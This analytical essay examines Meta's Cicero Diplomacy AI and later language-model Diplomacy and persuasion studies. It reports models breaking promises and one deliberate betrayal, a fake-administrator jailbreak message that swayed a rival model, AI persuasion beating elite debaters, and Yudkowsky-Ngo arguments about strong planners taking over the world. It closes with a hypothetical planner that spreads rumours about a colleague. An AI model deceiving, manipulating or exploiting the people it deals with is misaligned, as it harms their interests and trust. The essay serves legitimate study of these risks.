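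In the main test, *Democratizing Diplomacy* had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by 1925. A player's score is the number of years it survives plus its final number of centres, with a bonus for winning early. The published results imply that years are counted from 1900, so France would score 37 for reaching 1925 with 12 centres.

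| Model | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 35.4 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | Mistral | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 29.4 |

The published margins of error are about three points for the leading models, so their order is uncertain, but they are clearly ahead of the smallest models. These results don't show how the models would do against people or Cicero, because Devstral-Small controlled all the opponents. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Stronger general models have appeared since.

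Small changes to the prompts had large effects on how the models played. Mistral-Small at first ordered 58.9% of its units to hold, which wastes most turns. Increasingly forceful prompts, the last of which included the claim that holding meant a zero chance of winning, lowered this to 24.1%. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Cicero's developers instead set its caution and its willingness to depart from human play with numerical parameters such as $\lambda$.

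The researchers also tested persuasion in a position where all the other players regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of talks to improve its standing, using a method the researchers assigned, such as reason, a sincere apology or a lie. Mistral-Small played every power Turkey tried to persuade. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and lies and apologies both did markedly better than reason or appeals to fairness and empathy. A "jailbreak", a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, worked 31% of the time. Success meant only that the recipient stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, so the test does not show whether the recipient would have changed its orders.

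The jailbreak result suggests an advantage of Cicero's separate planner. A false message could mislead Cicero about what a player would do, but it could not change the planner's objective. When one language model both reads messages and chooses moves, a rival's text can act as an instruction.

To measure how reliably four models kept their promises, the researchers used two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One copy found promises in the models' messages, using eight games per model, and the other judged whether the next orders kept them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between.

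| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The table gives the share of each type of promise that the judge considered broken. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models understood the strategic consequences of their promises, making those they could easily keep and breaking those that most limited their freedom. But incompetence would produce a similar pattern, and many of the broken promises were probably mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which many of these models did too often anyway. A promise of support requires a correctly written order, and the list of possible orders in the prompt left out support for other players'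 units. According to its instructions, each model would also not see the full negotiations when writing its orders, so a promise missing from its summary could be lost.

These rates also can't be compared with the 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people that Wongkamjan and colleagues' program flagged as broken commitments. That figure is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise. The GPT-4o judges also counted vaguer statements, such as suggestions beginning with "Let's".

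One game does look like deliberate betrayal. Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy and demanded that it withdraw its armies. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. In its private diary, the model had written that moving from Tuscany to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings". Against o3, a stronger opponent, the same model agreed to give up Constantinople for a ceasefire and was soon eliminated. The researchers picked these two games as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often such outcomes occur.

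Li and colleagues compared models with people more directly, by giving language models situations from human games and classifying the tactics in the messages the models wrote. The models negotiated differently from people, and further training on human messages brought them closer. That may not make them much better at the game, because in the human games, a program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

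### Persuasion outside the game

Cicero was about half as good as people at getting others to change their orders. Newer language models have done much better at changing opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

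| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to a non-political chat. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

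Despite these results, the same models might not persuade Diplomacy players equally well. A player who takes a rival's advice may lose a supply centre, whereas someone who changes their mind about a policy in a survey loses nothing. The donations are closer to Diplomacy because they cost participants money, but the participants were not competing with the AI.

Much of the debating AI's lead came from how much it could write. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a person would, it only tied with the coached debaters. Cicero's short messages and five-minute turns left little room for an advantage in length or speed. The result also suggests that capping length and speed could be a simpler constraint than an intent, since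 it needs no model of what the AI is planning. A cap wouldn't make the AI honest, though, and the limited version was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

In these conversations, a prompt instructed the AI to argue for a given position and to rely on information. The AI tried to persuade people with claims about public policy, which a list of orders like Cicero's intents cannot represent.

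### Typed plans, written plans and open domains

The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* also wrote down an "intent". After each round of talks, the software asked them to state in ordinary language which moves they had agreed to and whether they meant to carry them out. Such a statement can express much more than a list of orders, including motives, doubts and a plan to betray someone. It is also easy for people to read, as Kimi-K2's diary was.

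Cicero's intent came before its messages and shaped them. In the later software, the model negotiated first, then described its intent, and then wrote its orders, but nothing required the orders to match the description. The researchers compared orders with promises but not with these written intents, so their rates cannot be used to distinguish a lie planned in advance from a later change of mind. Comparing the orders with the written intents would be a useful next step, although a model could also write a misleading intent.

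To build an interface like Cicero's for a program that negotiates the purchase of used vans, a company would first need a fixed vocabulary for the program's actions, such as the price it will pay, the payment date and the collection date. It could then train the dialogue model on past negotiations in which someone had labelled each message with the terms it referred to. Cicero's developers could label their messages automatically because webDiplomacy had recorded players' subsequent orders in a standard notation. Few other kinds of conversation come with a comparable record of what each person did next.

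The company could check a promise to pay £8,000 on Friday against the program's planned payment. To check a claim that another seller had offered a similar van for £7,500, it would have to add a field for rival offers and link each one to a real quotation. Each addition would need more labelled examples and a new test of how many false statements the check missed. Flattery, invented deadlines and false sympathy would be even harder to represent as fields. Even with Diplomacy's simple vocabulary, the check on Cicero's messages missed about a third of the contradictions in an early test.

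The interface would also have to control what the program did after the conversation. For example, the payment system could block any transfer that differed from the current plan. Preventing the kind of betrayal that Cicero's replanning allowed would require a record of the program's earlier promises and a rule that it keep them or warn the seller before changing its plan. Contracts like those of Kramár and colleagues could provide that record for the most important terms, because both sides would know exactly what counted as a breach.

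## In which senses Cicero was narrow

Cicero could not act outside the game of Diplomacy, and in that respect it was as narrow as a chess program. People who disagree about whether Cicero was narrow often have different limits in mind, and its design made some of those limits much tighter than others.

| Sense | What limited Cicero | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Only its share of the final score counted | Narrow |
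| Actions | Orders had to be legal, but messages could be almost any English text | Narrow in orders, broad in messages |
| Information | It received the board, orders and messages of one game | Narrow |
| Horizon | Nothing after 1908 counted, and it judged messages by one turn's orders | Narrow |
| Knowledge | Its planner dealt only in board positions, but its dialogue model had learned from internet text | Narrow in the planner, broader in the dialogue model |
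| Transfer | It could play only Diplomacy, on the standard map | Very narrow |
| Effects on people | It gained by changing what its opponents expected and did | Broad in means, small in stakes |

### Objective, actions and information

Cicero's score is calculated from supply centres and applies only within a game. A partner's friendship could raise it only by affecting who held those centres. But a narrow objective does not restrict the means of reaching it. Cicero's expected score could rise because a fleet had moved or because a person had believed a message.

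Cicero chose its orders from a fixed list of legal ones, but its messages were far less restricted. Its dialogue model used the vocabulary of about 50,000 text fragments from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Six fragments allow more combinations than the roughly 10²⁴ actions open to a player on one turn, although nearly all of the combinations are gibberish. Earlier negotiating programs were much more limited in what they could say. Brown and colleagues compare Cicero with agents that traded items in the board game Settlers of Catan using a small, fixed set of signals.

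The planner controlled only a little of this freedom, and the dialogue model chose most of the wording by imitating people.

While playing, Cicero received information only from the current game: the board, the orders, its own conversations and a few details such as the time since the last message. In live games, webDiplomacy's software removed personal details from players' messages before Cicero received them, and nothing in the input linked an opponent to earlier games. Although its sources were tightly limited, Cicero might still have to deal with any subject, since players could write about anything they liked.

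### Horizon and the blitz format

Cicero's short horizon hurt it less in the blitz league than it would in most negotiations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has played Diplomacy online, argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that Cicero was heavily optimised for the conditions in which it succeeded. Five-minute turns left people little time to think. Players were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect from one game to the next, and play stopped in the game year 1908, before a grudge could do Cicero much harm.

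Mowshowitz based much of this on a recorded game between one person, playing Russia, and six copies of Cicero. Russia got into serious trouble early. In about spring 1904, the player began asking what a bot would do, and his position improved. A copy of Cicero might threaten revenge after a betrayal, but it was much less likely than a person to spend later turns taking it, so the player could make gains that would have been dangerous against people.

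*On the Diplomacy AI* predicts that Cicero would do worse with longer turns and against people who knew what they were facing. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games that met both conditions, and Cicero still did better than the people. But most of the players were copies of Cicero, so those games don't show how a single Cicero would do against six people who had learned to exploit it.

One of the advantages Mowshowitz lists is doubtful. He thought Cicero did not give away its attacks by going quiet, as people often do. But in the recorded game, Austria failed to answer Russia during one turn. Russia's player took the silence as a sign of an attack and moved into Galicia, which the two had agreed to leave empty, and a war followed. Mowshowitz attributed the silence to a bug. Zijlstra's account of Cicero going silent when honest messages would have hurt it suggests another explanation,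 but deciding between them would require the logs from that turn.

### Knowledge and transfer

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the most detailed case that Cicero was narrow in knowledge and transfer. They wrote their essay three days after Meta announced Cicero, and Communications of the ACM also published it, with the subtitle "Hint: It's not all about scaling."

Marcus and Davis point out that engineers had divided Cicero into specialised modules before any training began. Preparing the training data took nearly as much work. Besides the archive of games and the language model's general text, the data included thousands of expert judgements of messages and many artificial examples made to train particular modules. They also note that Cicero tied messages to orders written in a formal notation. In their view, this design resembles older AI, in which programmers wrote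 much of a system's structure by hand, more than it resembles networks that learn nearly everything from data.

Marcus and Davis expected Cicero's structure to make it hard to adapt, even within Diplomacy. A person who knows the game could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with units that travel by air. They saw no simple way to present such a change to Cicero, and guessed that it would need retraining almost from scratch. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned entirely through self-play, so they thought adapting it to a 20-by-20 Go board would take very little human work. For a new version of Cicero, they wrote, researchers would have to wait until people had played 125,000 games.

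The developers had that many games, but nobody has established how many they needed. The argument is sound for the networks, however. The developers had added 109 entries to the dialogue model's vocabulary for the names of powers and regions and other common text, and everything the model had learned about moves concerned the standard map. Self-play could train a value function for the new map, but without human games there would be no anchor policy to keep Cicero's play compatible with people, which was DORA's problem. Other parts could be reused. A programmer could change the map in the simulator, which works out the position that a set of orders leads to, and the piKL formulas would work for any map.

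Marcus and Davis also say that Cicero played without directly representing thoughts a human player would have, such as the idea that threatening Germany might win its support or push it into an alliance with Russia. Cicero had no concept of a threat or an alliance, but its value-based filter estimated how each draft message would change Germany's orders, which is part of that reasoning.

Others saw Cicero as the result of a general trend. According to *On the Diplomacy AI*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, claimed that the scaling hypothesis had predicted AI's success at Diplomacy when researchers working on the game had not. This hypothesis holds that networks gain new abilities mainly from more data, more computation and greater size. Mowshowitz sided with Marcus because he thought how Meta had built Cicero was more informative than who had predicted the date.

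General language models have since played full games of Diplomacy with no training on it, so a program can negotiate and play the game without being limited to it. Cicero could do nothing else because of how Meta built it.

### Effects on people

People can accept all of this and still object to calling Cicero narrow. The board was bounded, but Cicero played with real people and talked to them in unrestricted English. Players could discuss any topic, including each other's trustworthiness, and make promises of general goodwill. Cicero's filter ranked messages by what readers would do after reading them, so the messages' effect on players' beliefs was part of how Cicero chose what to say.

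In the earlier example of France's attack on Burgundy, each ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of a German defence was worth 0.004 to Cicero. A chess program doesn't need this calculation because it can win without estimating what its opponent believes.

Brown and colleagues openly describe what can fairly be called persuasion. They write that two of the filters choose messages that reinforce the other player's belief in Cicero's intended action and "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent".

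Commenters on Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that Cicero's deception was so specific to its setting that it would not carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy. The commenter compared Cicero to computer opponents in the strategy game Civilization, which sometimes roll a die and attack despite a peace treaty. The comparison fits the way Cicero dropped promises when its plan changed, but it leaves out the filter, which, unlike a die roll, involved estimating what the other player had been led to expect.

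Another commenter worried that a hostile general AI could hold complex conversations with every person who mattered, much as Cicero talked to six players at once. Such an AI would be far more capable than Cicero, which is relevant mainly because it could easily run several conversations in parallel, while its opponents found this hard. A third commenter found the ability unsurprising and was more worried that Meta had described the work in terms of cooperation and played down the deception.

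Meta AI (2022) presented Cicero as progress towards agents that "negotiate, persuade, and work with people". Brown and colleagues note that the same technology could be used to teach or defraud people, and they call for more research into safeguards before anyone deploys it in real applications. Their warning applies to the method rather than to Cicero itself, which could not have planned a fraud because it had no way to represent a payment. Its procedure for scoring messages, however, would work just as well with money in place of supply centres.

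### Modelling people and checking the results

A program that predicts how people react may also be harder to check. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) gives reasons to be cautious about building artificial general intelligence around models of human preferences, judgements or behaviour. Both were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

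One of Kumar and Garrabrant's examples is an AI that designs a city's transit system, which people inspect before building it. If the AI knows about transport but little about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it also knows what people tend to approve of, the design might look good only because of that knowledge. They compare this with studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

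To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that 10% of an AI's designs are good and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the AI's knowledge of people raises the approval rate for bad designs to 60%, only one approved design in seven is good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

Cicero's opponents were in the same position as these inspectors. England had to judge from Cicero's messages whether an attack was coming, after Cicero's filter had discarded some of the drafts most likely to make England defend itself. A reassuring message was therefore weaker evidence of peace than one from a program that ignored England's reaction. Meta's researchers had better evidence, because they could read Cicero's intents and Cicero had no model of them.

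Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a mistake in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. The two were close in Cicero, because its developers could have let it announce false plans without retraining any part of its model of people.

Some of the other worries in *Thoughts on Human Models* don't apply to Cicero. One is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, but Cicero's prediction for England was just a list of at most 35 actions with a probability for each.

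Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their case is decisive, and they give several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. Even an abstract puzzle contains information about the people who designed it, and a transit system has to suit its passengers. Human models may also be the best way to get good performance. Diplomacy is a clear example of this, since DORA played poorly with people.

Some advise modelling people either very well or not at all, and deciding which early. Cicero's developers instead modelled in considerable detail which orders players would give, and almost nothing else about them. This kept the model simple enough to inspect, but it also meant that the planner could not detect when a message had frightened or humiliated someone, and it gave Cicero no reason to avoid sending such messages.

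### Whether strong planning stays in its domain

All the limits described so far applied to a program of roughly human strength. Some researchers think similar limits would fail for a much stronger planner. Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, debated this in writing in September 2021, a year before Cicero played in the league.

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. The two tasks are so similar that training for one also teaches the other. In his view, if likely successors of current methods could learn to do "sufficiently superhuman X", they would be extremely liable to "generalize to taking over the world". He thought this would depend on the task and probably happen more slowly with proving theorems. He described the dangerous process as a search, in any domain, for inputs whose results get a high score.

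Ngo asked about a planner that receives a situation and a goal, and writes plans only for situations it is not in. Yudkowsky replied that it might be somewhat safer, but that it would become dangerous without any internal change if somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation.

Ngo was less convinced that these abilities develop together. He thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be less inclined to pursue goals in it, because training on mathematics or science rewards power-seeking less than human evolution did. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, from later that month, starts from the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected.

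Cicero adds to Ngo's list. Its planner searched for actions whose predicted results scored highly, as in Yudkowsky's description, and it also modelled people and tried to influence them. It did this at a human level but could only play Diplomacy, which is strong evidence that negotiating with people does not require a general planner.

Cicero is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which was about systems far better than people. In the same exchange, he allowed that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects such as mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. Cicero was a strong player, but it has not been shown to be superhuman. Yudkowsky's list of especially dangerous tasks included modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail", whereas Cicero's model of people was crude.

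Cicero also did not have to learn how its actions affected its world, because its programmers supplied a simulator that applied the rules of Diplomacy exactly. The planner could represent no outcome except a position on the board. Nobody could carry out Yudkowsky's thought experiment by feeding Cicero the real world, because armies and fleets in 75 regions cannot represent a bank or a power station. Yudkowsky had described this kind of system as a possible intermediate case that reasons about causes in "only this one preprogrammed domain which you didn't learn in a general way". Both men's views are therefore consistent with Cicero having stayed within Diplomacy.

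Yudkowsky expected training to discover general problem-solving methods because they help with many subproblems at once. But Cicero's programmers wrote its search procedure themselves, and training only had to produce networks that predicted orders, scores or text. Yudkowsky had suggested that abilities might spread more slowly in systems that keep search separate from learned pattern recognition, although he warned that this was not a general formula for safety.

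Cicero illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a limit on an AI's attention can fail if the data the AI still receives depend on past events. He was replying to Ngo's suggestion that an AI trained only on short tasks might lose track of longer ones. The planner stored no plan from one turn to the next, but Cicero's networks received the conversation, including its own earlier messages, each time they ran. An alliance that Cicero had proposed in 1902 could therefore still affect its predictions and messages in 1904.

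A real test of the thesis would need a planner that had learned its own model of the world from broad data and was much better than people at its task. If such a planner still showed no ability outside that task, Yudkowsky's position would be harder to defend.

### Moving the design to a staff rota

Another task Marcus and Davis mention is negotiating a team's work schedule. To adapt Cicero to negotiate for one of seven nurses who are settling next month's weekend shifts through private messages, developers would have to replace most of the system.

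| Part of Cicero | What Diplomacy supplied | What the rota would need |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact rules for the result of any orders | A model of who turns up and how the ward copes |
| Actions | A list of legal orders | Shifts, swaps, later favours and appeals to a manager |
| Value function | A known scoring formula for all seven players | Each nurse's preferences |
| Anchor policy | 125,261 recorded games | Records of what people agreed and then did |
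| Self-play | As many practice games as the computers could run | Practice rotas, only as realistic as the simulator |
| Intents | Orders in a standard notation | A notation for offers, conditions and promises |
| Filters | Examples of bad Diplomacy messages | Examples of bad messages about work |

The developers could keep the underlying language model, the piKL formulas and the procedure for scoring draft messages, but they would have to train the networks again. Training Cicero's dialogue model alone had taken 100,000 steps on 256 graphics processors.

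The preferences are hard to replace. piKL predicts people partly from what they stand to gain, and Diplomacy's scoring formula gave Cicero this information about every opponent. No such formula exists for what a free weekend is worth to a colleague. Suppose a nurse called Priya, judging by her habits, is equally likely to accept or refuse a shift swap, and the program estimates that accepting is worth 0.03 more to her than refusing. With $\lambda$ at 0.03, it predicts a 73% chance that she will accept. If accepting would actually leave her 0.03 worse off, because she looks after her father that weekend, the same calculation gives 27%. The program could therefore badly mispredict her answer even with a perfect record of her habits.

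It could learn about her father only by handling personal information, which Cicero's developers had tried to keep out. webDiplomacy removed personal details from the archive automatically, and it missed none in a check against 100 games redacted by hand. People negotiating over shifts often need to discuss illness and childcare. A program would need such details to avoid making unreasonable requests, but it could also use them to pressure people more effectively.

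Using Cicero for fraud would require similar replacements. Meta published Cicero's code but said it would not release the players' messages, which would have been little help to a swindler anyway. A swindler would need records linking what victims read to what they then paid, and a way to predict whether the bank would stop the transfer.

The developers could keep the rota simulator simple by writing rules for seven nurses and eight shifts, with two nurses needed on each shift, and letting the planner consider nothing else. The planner would then be about as confined as Cicero, and it could not evaluate an offer to cover a Tuesday instead or foresee that an exhausted colleague might resign.

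To remove these weaknesses, they could replace the simulator with a model that had learned how people and workplaces behave in general, and let the planner propose any action it could describe in words. The planner could then find that complaining to the manager, or spreading a rumour about Priya, would get its client more free weekends. It would still use the piKL formulas, but without the hand-written rules and fixed list of actions that had confined Cicero to the game.
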